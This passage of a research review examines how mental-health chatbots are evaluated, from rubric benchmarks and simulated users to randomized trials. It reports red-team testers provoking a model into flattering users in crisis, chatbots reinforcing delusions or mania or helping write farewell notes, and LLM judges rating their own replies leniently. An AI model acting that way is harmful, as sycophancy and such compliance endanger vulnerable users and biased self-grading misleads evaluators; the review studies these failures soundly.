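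The study is small. It ran each scenario five times, and the failure with the teenager occurred in two conversations. Its measurements are also less well validated than those of *DistressBench*. Nobody had compared the LLM judge's scores with those of human experts, and the first author's company owns the scoring platform.

### Reconciling the two studies

One study found that clinicians can't agree on how to rate single turns, while the other found a serious failure by rating single turns. Both findings can be right, because a failure can be confined to one turn even if clinicians don't agree on how to rate turns in general. An LLM judge can produce a clear curve by applying its own standard consistently, but the curve doesn't show whether clinicians would accept that standard.

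The clinicians' disagreement probably had more to do with the question they were asked than with scoring turns. They also disagreed about whether they would send last replies, but they agreed far better when they applied specific criteria to last replies. A clinician asked "Is this reply safe?" must decide how much a missing phone number or a slightly cold tone matters, whereas "Does it give the number of a crisis line?" has a fairly clear answer.

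Evaluators could therefore apply specific criteria at every turn and decide in advance when each one must be met. For example, a model would have to recognize a disclosure of self-harm in its next reply, give a phone number at least once, and never make a dangerous suggestion. In the invented conversation, these criteria would credit the phone number and penalize the harmful suggestion, as the any-reply rule does. Unlike that rule, they would also penalize a model that noticed a crisis five turns late. Neither study tested this approach, so we don't know whether clinicians would agree on when each criterion must be met.

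A fixed script can't show how a person would respond to a model's reply, however good the scoring rule is. *DistressBench* checked 18 conversations with four models and found that the scripted user messages still made sense after at least 90% of the new replies. But a message can make sense without being what a real person would have said. In the self-harm scenario, the script has the teenager keep talking to GPT-4o after it misses the crisis, when a real teenager might have closed the app. Such a test can't show whether a reply would make someone disengage or feel relieved. Tests with simulated users who respond to the model try to address this.

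### Judging whole conversations and sessions

Some evaluations score the conversation as a whole. In *K-Bench* (2026), clinicians rate complete transcripts of AI systems talking with simulated patients and reach a consensus rating, and the researchers calibrate an automated judge to match it. A panel that included clinicians and people who had received mental health support decided that the test should cover more than crisis detection, so it also assesses whether the system can hold a competent conversation while exploring the risk.

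Raters who read the whole transcript can notice repetition, bad timing and questions that the system never asked, but they may not be able to say where the conversation went wrong. *DistressBench* includes a separate set of 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to provoke one model into bad behavior. They succeeded in 18, most often by getting it to flatter or agree with a user in crisis. The labels apply to whole conversations, so they don't show at which exchange the model failed.

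OpenAI's MentalHealthBench, released in September 2026, covers everyday problems such as stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies, but it still evaluates responses rather than outcomes. According to *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it. OpenAI criticizes most earlier tests for concentrating on emergencies and using broad, predefined criteria. The wider coverage is an improvement because most people who want support are not in immediate danger. It also makes measuring outcomes more important. Experts can name some things that a reply must contain in an emergency, but it is harder to say in advance what will help someone who is lonely or arguing with a partner.

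Researchers have also rated AI systems on scales made for human therapists. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, describes one such study, published in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*. The chatbots showed a lot of empathy but didn't consistently adapt cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) techniques to individual users. Perryman (2026), in *AI Chatbots Show Promise in Therapy, But Can They Deliver Personalised Care?*, also reports that chatbots show some CBT skills but perform inconsistently.

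Therapist scales can be used to compare AI systems with people, and a rating for adaptation comes closer to measuring responsiveness than a count of techniques does. But these scales are still process measures, because they rate how well someone delivers a treatment. For example, scales for cognitive behavioral therapy typically reward setting an agenda and reviewing homework. In the transcripts that Ewbank and colleagues analyzed, doing more of either was associated with only slightly higher odds of improvement. A high empathy rating is also less informative for a chatbot than for a therapist, because chatbots write warmly in nearly every conversation.

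### Checking the scores against outcomes

Neither *DistressBench* nor the comparison of GPT models has checked its scores against what happened to real people. The Scale AI researchers explicitly make no claim that their scores correlate with real-world harm, and the GPT study had no human participants. *K-Bench* treats clinicians' consensus as its standard. HealthBench uses simulated conversations, so researchers have no real help-seekers to follow up. To validate such a test, researchers would have to find out whether people who talk to higher-scoring systems do better than those who talk to lower-scoring ones.

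Reports of progress have the same limitation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behavior, after OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts. That is a large change in what ChatGPT writes, but the percentage doesn't measure any change in users' distress.

There is only weak evidence that rubric scores match even clinicians' overall opinions. In *DistressBench*, replies that clinicians would have sent met 66.5% of the criteria, compared with 58.2% for replies they wouldn't have sent. If we pick one reply of each kind at random, the one the clinician would have sent scores higher about 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. The clinicians barely agreed with each other on these ratings, so the true relationship could be stronger.

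AI models' judgments often differ from the rubrics too. The researchers showed each of 22 models one of its own replies that had failed a criterion, next to a reply that met it. For 85% of the lost points, the model correctly identified which reply met the criterion but didn't rate it as the better message. When the criterion concerned crisis resources, the models explicitly defended leaving them out 39.4% of the time.

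The models may be wrong, and they tend to prefer their own replies. But a crisis number in every message can also feel dismissive, and some of the young adults whom LaForge and colleagues interviewed felt that human counselors moved on to resources too quickly. The experts who write a rubric decide whether a reply should include a resource. To test that decision, researchers would have to compare people who received the resource with similar people who didn't, and find out whether the first group used it and how both groups were afterwards.

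## AI evaluations that use simulated help-seekers

In a scripted test, every model receives the same prewritten user messages. Any change in the user's distress is therefore fixed in advance, and scoring distress from those messages would give every model the same result.

A simulated user responds to what the model says, so researchers can score how the user's state changes as well as how the model behaves.

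### The parts of a simulation

A simulation needs a persona, which describes who the user is and what is troubling them. It also has a hidden state, which is anything about the user that the helper can't see, such as their current mood or a fact they haven't mentioned. An update rule determines how each reply changes that state, a stopping rule determines when the conversation ends, and a judge scores the conversation.

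These parts can differ a lot between evaluations. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) measured how users' moods changed, while *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how risky the chatbots' replies became. The second paper is an early version of the audit of nine chatbots later published in *Nature Medicine*.

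| Part | Tan and colleagues | Weilnhammer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | One of 118 distressing situations, such as overwork | One of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis, combined with one of six aims, such as getting permission for something risky |
| Hidden state | Bad news that reaches the user partway through | The persona itself, which the chatbot doesn't see |
| Update rule | GPT-4o writes the user's reaction | Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the user's reaction |
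| Stopping rule | After 40 turns | After 10 turns, or earlier if Claude judges the test complete |
| Judge | A model that scores the user's mood | A model that scores the chatbot's behavior |

In both evaluations, a language model writes what the user might say next, so the effect of a reply depends on what that model has learned about how people respond to support. Neither evaluation has an explicit update rule, such as "asking about the cause lowers distress by one point".

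### Estimating a simulated user's mood

Tan and colleagues wrote 328 distressing situations and 1,152 pieces of bad news to go with them. In one situation, an overworked project manager receives a harsh email from a colleague at turn 21. The helper never sees the email and has to work out from the manager's next message that something has happened.

The researchers used 118 of the situations, each with zero, one or three pieces of bad news. GPT-4o played the user, and 18 models took turns playing the helper, with instructions to use a particular technique, such as helping the user see the situation differently.

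After each turn, a separate model rated how well the conversation fitted the statement that the user felt positive (*p*) and the statement that the user felt negative (*n*). The mood score *s* runs from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive):

*s* = exp(*p*/10) ÷ [exp(*p*/10) + exp(*n*/10)]

Dividing by 10 keeps the scores away from the extremes. If *p* is 5 higher than *n*, the score is 0.62, whereas without the division it would be 0.99.

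The model also needs to know how the user felt one turn earlier. Tan and colleagues didn't want to use the previous mood score for this, because something lasting, such as the user's personality, could affect both moods and make one seem to cause the other. They instead drew eight possible earlier moods at random, estimated the current mood for each and averaged the results. They drew them from a normal distribution whose mean at turn *t* is

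μ(*t*) = μ(0) × exp[−*k*(*t* − 1)]

Here 0 is a neutral mood, μ(0) is a negative starting value, and *k* sets how fast the mean approaches neutral. If μ(0) is −0.8 and *k* is 0.1, both invented values, the assumed mood would be −0.33 at turn 10 and −0.02 at turn 40.

The simulated users' assumed mood moves toward neutral however badly the helper is doing, so the evaluation assumes part of what it is supposed to measure. This could make users seem to recover when they haven't. The same assumption applied to all 18 models, so it probably doesn't distort their ranking much. But it weakens the finding that users who received no bad news returned to a neutral mood fairly quickly.

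Tan and colleagues checked the mood scores against human labels for 2,112 conversations from two general dialogue collections. The scores matched the labels for about 75% of the Chinese conversations and 90% of the English ones. The sample excluded neutral conversations and kept only those where three annotators and the original label all agreed, so including harder cases would probably have lowered the match. The labels were also only "positive" or "negative", so comparing scores with them can't establish whether a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 is a real improvement.

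### From moods to a score

Tan and colleagues summarize each trajectory with three measures. The baseline emotional level is the average mood over *T* turns:

baseline level = [*s*(1) + *s*(2) + … + *s*(*T*)] ÷ *T*

The emotional centroid position is a pair of averages, the user's mood before each exchange and the mood after it.

Emotional trajectory volatility is meant to reward a helper for lifting low moods and preventing relapses. Despite its name, a higher value is supposed to be better. The original formula sorts moods into levels and compares how often users move up and down between them. A single conversation has too few turns for that, so in practice the researchers calculate

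volatility = sum over all turns of [1 − *s*(*t* − 1)] × [*s*(*t*) − *s*(*t* − 1)], divided by *T*

The first bracket gives more weight to changes that start from a low mood. The table applies the measures to two invented four-turn conversations that start and end at the same mood:

| | Steady improvement | Large swings |
|---|---|---|
| Mood scores, from *s*(0) to *s*(4) | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 |
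| Baseline level | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Centroid position | 0.35 before, 0.45 after | 0.35 before, 0.45 after |
| Volatility | 0.065 | 0.1325 |

For steady improvement, volatility is (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.065. With large swings, it is (0.8 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.1325, so the helper whose user got much worse in the second turn scores about twice as high.

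This happens because the formula weights each change by the mood before it. The fall from 0.6 to 0.1 subtracts 0.20, but regaining only four-fifths of that loss adds 0.36. The original formula weights each change by the lower of its two moods, so a fall and a rise between the same two moods get equal weight. With that weighting, the scores in the example are almost the same (0.065 and 0.070).

A little algebra shows how much this matters in long conversations. The practical formula is equal to

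volatility = {[1 − *s*(0)]² − [1 − *s*(*T*)]² + the sum of all squared changes in mood} ÷ 2*T*

The first two terms depend only on the first and last moods and together can't exceed 1, but the squared changes add up over the whole conversation. If the mood moves by 0.2 every turn, in either direction, 40 turns contribute 40 × 0.04 = 1.6. That is more than the first two terms can add when a helper brings someone from the worst possible mood to the best.

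The gap between the centroid position's two averages can't distinguish steady improvement from large swings, though Tan and colleagues treat it as a sign of consistency. All the moods between the first and last cancel out, so the gap equals [*s*(*T*) − *s*(0)] ÷ *T*, the total change divided by the number of turns.

The baseline level is therefore the easiest measure to interpret. In English, it ranged from 33.9 out of 100 for Mistral's model to 49.0 for Kimi K2, with ChatGPT-4o at 48.9. Models designed for role-play did no better than general ones. Seventeen of the 18 models scored lower in Chinese than in English, though the mood scores were also less accurate in Chinese.

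### Whole conversations in research on emotional support

Researchers often test AI systems for emotional support by comparing each reply with one that a human supporter wrote. Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* and also had their models hold whole conversations with a simulated user.

In the reply test, GPT-5 used exactly the same strategies as the human supporter, in the same order, in only 0.7% of replies. The best small model the researchers had trained on such conversations did so in 33.5%. The small model is probably not that much better at supporting people, because the test mostly measures imitation and another strategy may work just as well. For whole conversations, the researchers instead assessed whether a model kept up its support, adapted its strategies and helped the user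 toward relief. They report that these conversations were more successful when a model could combine several strategies in one reply.

Differences between systems may appear only after several turns. In *EmoTrace*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to record its reading of the user's emotion, its chosen strategy and its own emotional tone with each reply. The model can refer to these records later in the conversation. A judge scored every exchange, and the researchers added up the scores over three, five or eight turns.

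EmoTrace only matched the strongest competing system over three turns, but clearly outperformed it over five and eight. In a blind comparison of 240 pairs of eight-turn conversations, human raters also preferred EmoTrace.

The growing lead doesn't prove that the benefits of good replies build on each other, because each score is a sum over all turns so far. A system that scored 0.02 points higher on each exchange would lead by 0.06 after three turns and 0.16 after eight. Better evidence is that the full EmoTrace system scored 2.64 after eight turns, while a version that didn't keep records scored 2.21. However, two small language models with about 3 billion parameters each played the users, and they may not have reacted much like people.

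Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, value a strategy by what happens after it. Their system tries different strategies at the same point in a conversation, simulates up to three further exchanges for each, and averages the scores of the replies in them. A judge rates every reply from 0 to 5 on four criteria, which the researchers combine like this:

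score = (0.1 × empathy + 0.1 × information quality + 0.1 × naturalness + 0.2 × strategy) ÷ 2.5

A reply rated 4, 3, 4 and 5 would score 0.84. This method can reward a question that helps two turns later, but it measures that benefit by the grades of later replies. Unless the judge's strategy rating reflects the user's state, a series of well-written replies will score highly even if the user feels no better.

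### Testing whether chatbots make problems worse

Weilnhammer and colleagues looked for replies that reinforce a user's problem and didn't try to measure improvement. For example, if a chatbot reassures a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder that something isn't contaminated, the person feels relief, which encourages them to ask again.

Each of the 30 personas talked to each of the nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations. Risk stayed low in some conversations, while in others it rose gradually, rose early and stayed high, or rose and then fell. On average, risk was highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

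The stopping rule makes it harder to tell how risk develops over time. According to a reviewer in the study's *Peer Review File*, when a conversation ended early, the analysis repeated its last risk score through turn 10. If a chatbot scored 2, 3 and 8 and the conversation then stopped, it would count as scoring 8 for another seven turns, although its score might have fallen if the conversation had continued. The reviewer asked the researchers to justify this or redo the analysis, and was satisfied with the revised study.

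The same reviewer objected that rising risk doesn't prove that the user and the chatbot influence each other, because a chatbot might get worse whatever the user writes. The researchers tested this in the published study by replacing a single concerning reply early in a conversation. Later exchanges became safer, according to the University of Oxford.

Simulation is particularly useful for this kind of experiment because researchers can return to the same point in a conversation, change one reply and continue. They can then estimate the effect of that reply, although only on the simulated user.

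The simulated users deliberately pushed the chatbots toward bad behavior, so the study doesn't show how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use.

### Using real conversations to make simulations realistic

In August 2026, Transluce, an organization that studies how AI systems behave, published results from a much larger evaluation of more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of AI models. The simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges checked the conversations for 14 behaviors that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

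To make the simulated users more realistic, Transluce used anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support. Such data could show, for instance, how long people's messages are and how directly they mention a crisis. It can't show how the same people would have reacted to a different model, because it includes only their reactions to the replies they received.

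The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69 to 82%. Recent models almost never endorsed suicide. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. For example, some models helped users write farewell notes or wrote fiction whose details suggested it was about the user's own suicide.

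Transluce can repeat a simulation with the same user profiles, so its comparison avoids the confounding that arises in real usage data when different models attract different people. The drop from at least 69% to at most 36% is therefore good evidence that newer models behave more safely with these users. Many of the simulated users were intentionally difficult cases, so these percentages are not estimates of how often real conversations with people in crisis go wrong. Transluce also had to test the older models through the developer interface, because the consumer apps no longer offered them.

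Transluce also found that newer models more often helped users connect with human support. This behavior is a process measure, like the others, because a simulated user can't call a friend or a crisis line.

### How realistic the users' reactions are

For the *Nature Medicine* version of their study, Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate the simulated users' messages for realism and the chatbots' replies for safety. Across 491 ratings, the average realism score was 4.14 out of 5. The clinicians' safety ratings correlated at 0.49 with the LLM judge's and at 0.41 with each other's. The judge therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, though that agreement was only moderate.

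A clinician can confirm that a simulated user's message is realistic, for example that somebody might write "thanks, that helps a bit" after a certain reply, but not how many real users would write it and how many would close the app. To know whether simulated users react like real ones, researchers would have to compare how readily both groups disclose things, resist suggestions, leave the conversation and feel better.

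Simulated users may be too cooperative. Tan and colleagues' simulated users all stayed for 40 turns, whereas real texters often leave before closure or feel just as depressed afterwards. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ in many ways. But a simulation in which nobody leaves and most users soon recover will make support look easier than it is.

A more basic problem is that the simulating model determines what helps. Suppose we ask a language model to play the student from the invented conversations A and B, and tell it only that the student can't sleep because of exams. Its training data contains many texts in which gratitude follows a warm, validating reply, so the simulated student may calm down after the six warm replies in A and take offense at the blunt question in B. The simulation would then rank A above B, the opposite of what happened in the original example.

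If we added to the persona that the student has secretly dropped out and will admit it only if asked directly, B would win, but only because we had written a persona that rewards direct questions. In both cases, the result depends on an assumption about good support, built into either the model or the persona. If a similar language model also judges the conversation, it may share that assumption and confirm the result.

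Results might also be biased toward chatbots related to the model that plays the users. GPT-4o played the users in Tan and colleagues' study, where ChatGPT-4o had the second-highest average mood in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study and was also the safest chatbot tested. Neither result proves favoritism, since Kimi K2 came first in Tan and colleagues' study and Claude may in fact be safer. But the reviewer noticed that Claude, as a judge, rated its own replies as less concerning than GPT-5.2 did. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.9, but they could correlate that strongly even if one judge was consistently more lenient. Evaluators could have several unrelated models play the users and check whether the ranking stays the same, although models trained on similar text may share mistakes.

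Simulations provide more convincing evidence that a chatbot fails than that it helps. If a chatbot encourages a delusion in response to a message that a real person might plausibly send, that is a fault however the person would have reacted, but a claim that a chatbot reduces distress depends entirely on how the person reacts.

According to Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*, the researcher Jared Moore concluded after one study of chatbots that simulations weren't enough to understand how AI interacts with mental health, and turned to records of real conversations. Such records could also help test the simulations. Researchers could give a simulated user the first half of many real conversations and let it continue each one. They could then check whether it leaves, opens up and feels better about as often as the real people did, and after the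 same kinds of replies.

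## Randomized trials that measure people after supportive conversations

In a randomized trial, researchers assign people to different kinds of conversation at random, then give everyone the same questionnaires. With enough participants, the groups start out about equally distressed, lonely and ready to change, and also similar in ways that nobody measured. This separates the helper's effect from differences between the people who came for help, which records of real conversations mix together. A trial also measures how people react, while simulated users show only how a language model predicts they will.

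What a difference between the groups means depends on the comparison group:

| Comparison group | What a better result in the chatbot group shows |
|---|---|
| Waiting list | Getting the chatbot is better than getting nothing yet |
| Ordinary conversation | Talking about a problem is better than talking about something else |
| Another chatbot | One chatbot works better than the other |
| Human helper | The chatbot works better than this particular form of human help |

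Random assignment protects against confounding only when researchers compare the whole groups as assigned. If they compare heavy users with light users, or people who followed advice with people who didn't, they face the same confounding as in observational data.

### Therabot

Therabot is a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained on dialogues modeled on cognitive behavioral therapy. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) describes their trial, which appeared in NEJM AI. The trial enrolled 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. For four weeks, 106 of them received daily prompts to use Therabot, and they kept access for another four weeks without prompts. The other 104 got access after eight weeks.

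After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting-list group, on a scale from 0 to 27. The estimated effect is the difference, 3.5 points. In a before-and-after study, the estimate would have been the full 6.13 points, even though people without Therabot improved 43% as much. Anxiety and eating symptoms also fell more with Therabot, and symptoms were still lower at eight weeks.

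Comparing a treatment with a waiting list can make the treatment look better than it is. People who know that help is coming may put off looking for it elsewhere, while people who have just received a new chatbot expect to improve, which may affect how they answer the questionnaires. But the comparison is still relevant because many people would otherwise get no treatment. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider in the United States.

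The trial can't show which part of Therabot helped, because users spent about six hours with it and received daily reminders while staff monitored the conversations. According to a summary of the trial by Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*), staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The summary recommends that future trials use an active comparison group.

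### Newer chatbot trials

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, which randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to a waiting list, face-to-face group therapy or an AI platform called Kai. After 12 weeks, anxiety on a scale from 0 to 21 had fallen by 2.17 points more with Kai than with group therapy, and by 2.15 points more than on the waiting list.

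Those two numbers are almost the same, so group therapy reduced anxiety no more than waiting did. Kai outperformed a treatment that apparently wasn't working for anxiety, which is weak evidence that it would outperform an effective one. Group therapy did seem to help with well-being, since Kai's lead was 9.16 points over the waiting list but only 5.72 over group therapy. Depression fell by 1.99 points more with Kai than on the waiting list, but Kai had no such advantage over group therapy. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress didn't differ between the groups.

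Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that Kai's advantages in anxiety and well-being were still there three months later, but by then about 35% of each group had dropped out. The comparison can be unfair even when dropout is equal, because people may leave each group for different reasons. Suppose half the people in each group of 100 improve. If 35 people leave the chatbot group because it isn't helping them, 50 of the remaining 65 will have improved, or 77%. If 35 people leave the other group for unrelated reasons, about 50% of those who remain will have improved. The same caution applies to the trial of an AI well-being tool in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, which followed 486 students for six weeks. In the last week, 74% of one group and 70% of the other completed the survey, and 66% of all participants completed all four surveys.

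Other recent trials were too small to support firm conclusions. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone. The therapy chatbot's users did somewhat better on depression and anxiety, but the differences between the groups were not significant.

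A rough formula shows why. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, a trial needs about

people per group = 16 ÷ *d*²

With about 62 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of half a standard deviation or more. A comparison between two chatbots would be the most useful to someone choosing between AI systems, but it would need more participants, because two chatbots will probably differ less from each other than a chatbot differs from no chatbot. If the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations, a trial needs 400 people per group.

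*GenAI-DBT* (2026) compared three ways of teaching mindfulness skills over 30 days: a website, a chatbot and a generative AI system. Each group had 15 students, so only a difference of about one standard deviation or more would have been easy to detect. Three students dropped out, all from the chatbot and generative AI groups, and the main analysis excluded them.

*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports a trial of the chatbot Wysa among patients waiting for therapy in London. The main obstacle was recruitment. The researchers invited 625 patients, but only 76 entered the trial, and 30 of those were lost to follow-up. Over 12 weeks, depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Results varied so much between patients that the trial can't rule out a meaningful benefit or harm from Wysa.

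Pooling trials gives more precise averages. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a meta-analysis, found an average benefit for depression of 0.40 standard deviations in ten studies with 1,301 participants. At that size, a randomly chosen chatbot user would do better than a randomly chosen person in the comparison group about 61% of the time. For anxiety, eight studies with 1,161 participants showed almost no effect (0.03), which conflicts with the result for Kai. The depression results varied a lot between studies, so 0.40 does not reliably predict the benefit of any particular chatbot.

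### Advice that people follow without feeling better

Most people who talk to AI systems about their problems use general chatbots, not ones designed for therapy. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested whether one such conversation helps. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK, who each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine groups discussed a personal issue about health, work or relationships, and the ninth discussed hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

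By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had.

Yet people who discussed a personal issue were no better off than those who discussed hobbies. The researchers combined ten questionnaires about mood, symptoms and well-being into one score. Immediately after the conversation, discussing a personal issue lowered this score by 0.09 relative to discussing hobbies. At follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation close to 1, so any lasting advantage over a chat about hobbies was probably tiny.

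Everyone in the trial had a conversation, so both kinds of conversation might have helped equally. But well-being in both groups returned to roughly its starting level, which makes a large shared benefit unlikely. A more serious limitation is that the participants hadn't come for help. Most raised fairly minor problems, which left little room for improvement, and the result may not apply to someone in crisis.

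Among people with personal problems, those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, by 0.11 at follow-up. In the hobby group, people who followed the chatbot's suggestions also improved more, by 0.17. Without the hobby group, the researchers might have concluded that the advice worked. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated, or more inclined to report both that they acted and that they feel well.

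The averages don't seem to hide a group that the advice harmed. About 6 to 8% of participants got noticeably worse and moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety, with similar rates in all groups. However, the researchers used software to filter out harmful replies before participants saw them, and ordinary chatbots may not filter as strictly. In a later review of the flagged replies, 0.09% of everything GPT-4o wrote was judged potentially harmful.

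Poor advice probably doesn't explain the missing benefit. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) found that leading AI models gave better single answers to questions about well-being than crowdsourced human advice. But good advice may take longer than three weeks to help, and participants may have followed it less than they said. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) measured a real decision instead. Participants got advice on how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to another person's, but neither changed how they split the money.

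### Four weeks of daily use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked.

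Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did the time participants spent with other people. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

Participants who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less social, even after adjustment for their starting scores. But usage time was not randomized: participants chose how long to talk beyond a five-minute minimum, and someone whose month was going badly may have talked more.

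The comparison between text and voice is more relevant to grading replies. LLM judges classified 47% of the chatbot's messages as empathetic in the text group, 43% with the engaging voice and 29% with the neutral voice. The text group also received the most validation. Yet at equal levels of use, text users ended up slightly lonelier than voice users, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a 1-to-4 scale, and more dependent on the chatbot, by 0.07 to 0.11 points on a 1-to-5 scale.

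Comparing people at equal levels of use weakens this result, because the mode itself affected use. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 6.2 for the engaging one. Comparing text and engaging-voice users who each spent six minutes a day therefore means comparing unusually keen users with typical ones, which brings back some of the confounding that random assignment had removed. The advantages of voice also shrank among heavy users.

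Text and voice differ in much more than empathy, so comparing the two voice groups is a better test of empathy's effect. The engaging voice group received about 1.5 times as many empathetic replies as the neutral voice group, but loneliness was almost the same in both.

### Changing one behavior at a time

To test whether a particular way of talking helps, researchers can give everyone the same AI model and change only that behavior. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this with "relationship-seeking", which is close to warmth and includes humor, expressions of emotion, personal disclosures and signs of interest in the user.

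The researchers made five versions of Llama 3.1, an AI model with 70 billion parameters, ranging from very cold to very warm. To do this, they used a steering vector, a list of numbers that can be added to the model's internal activity. Adding more of it made the replies warmer, and subtracting it made them more formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to the versions and asked them to talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of these participants, 89% completed the study.

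The table shows the average difference between the warm and cold versions. The first six rows use scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| User feels understood and connected | +10.3 |
| User feels sad when conversations end | +6.0 |
| Mood right after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
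| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

Participants liked the warm versions more and felt better understood, but their depression, anxiety and general well-being were no better a month later. The 95% interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05, so even a small average benefit is unlikely.

Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A company that chose between the versions by first impressions would have overestimated how much people would like the warm ones later. Some participants also wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependence. They estimate that this pattern affected one additional person for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

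This is the most direct experimental evidence here on warmth, and it agrees with the analysis of Crisis Text Line counselors in which the apparent benefit of a positive tone disappeared. But relationship-seeking combines several behaviors that the trial can't separate. For example, a chatbot claiming to have had similar experiences differs from a counselor noticing that a texter is frightened. As in the advice study, most participants came for reasons other than distress.

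In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, asking GPT-4o for actionable suggestions instead of general ones made no difference to well-being, though the instruction barely changed how much advice it gave. Giving it background information about the participant raised well-being at follow-up slightly, by 0.05, but well-being was still no higher than after a chat about hobbies. This weakly supports the finding from the child abuse hotline that tailored replies are associated with success. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants' emotional and social health was no better with a model that could draw on earlier conversations than with one that couldn't.

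The closest tests of validation are the experiments in which flattery made people less willing to repair a conflict. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) quotes the lead researcher, Myra Cheng: "By default, AI advice does not tell people that they’re wrong". These experiments measured intentions, so they can't show whether any relationships suffered. Giving reasons may also matter. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when it was badly justified.

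The conversation topic had a small effect in all three of the larger studies. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional topics for a month had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. Fang and colleagues found that people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who could choose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot. In the advice study, people who discussed a personal issue felt worse at first than those who talked about hobbies. Thinking about a problem may make it affect people's answers more when they fill out the questionnaire. The effect could differ for people who were already worrying about the problem.

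### A course that taught friends to help each other

None of these experiments varied whether the helper asked questions before giving advice. Bernecker, Williams and colleagues (2020) came closer in *Nonprofessional Peer Support to Improve Mental Health*, a trial with human helpers. They created an online course that taught people to listen, restate what the other person said, ask open questions and hold back on advice. They recruited 30 pairs of people, mostly friends. Half took the four-week course immediately and half took it later.

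At each visit, the two partners took turns talking about something stressful in their lives for 30 minutes each. Coders who didn't know which pairs had taken the course classified everything the helper said:

| Share of what the helper said | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Restating what the partner said | 3% | 25% |
| Trying to influence the partner, for example with advice | 34% | 8% |
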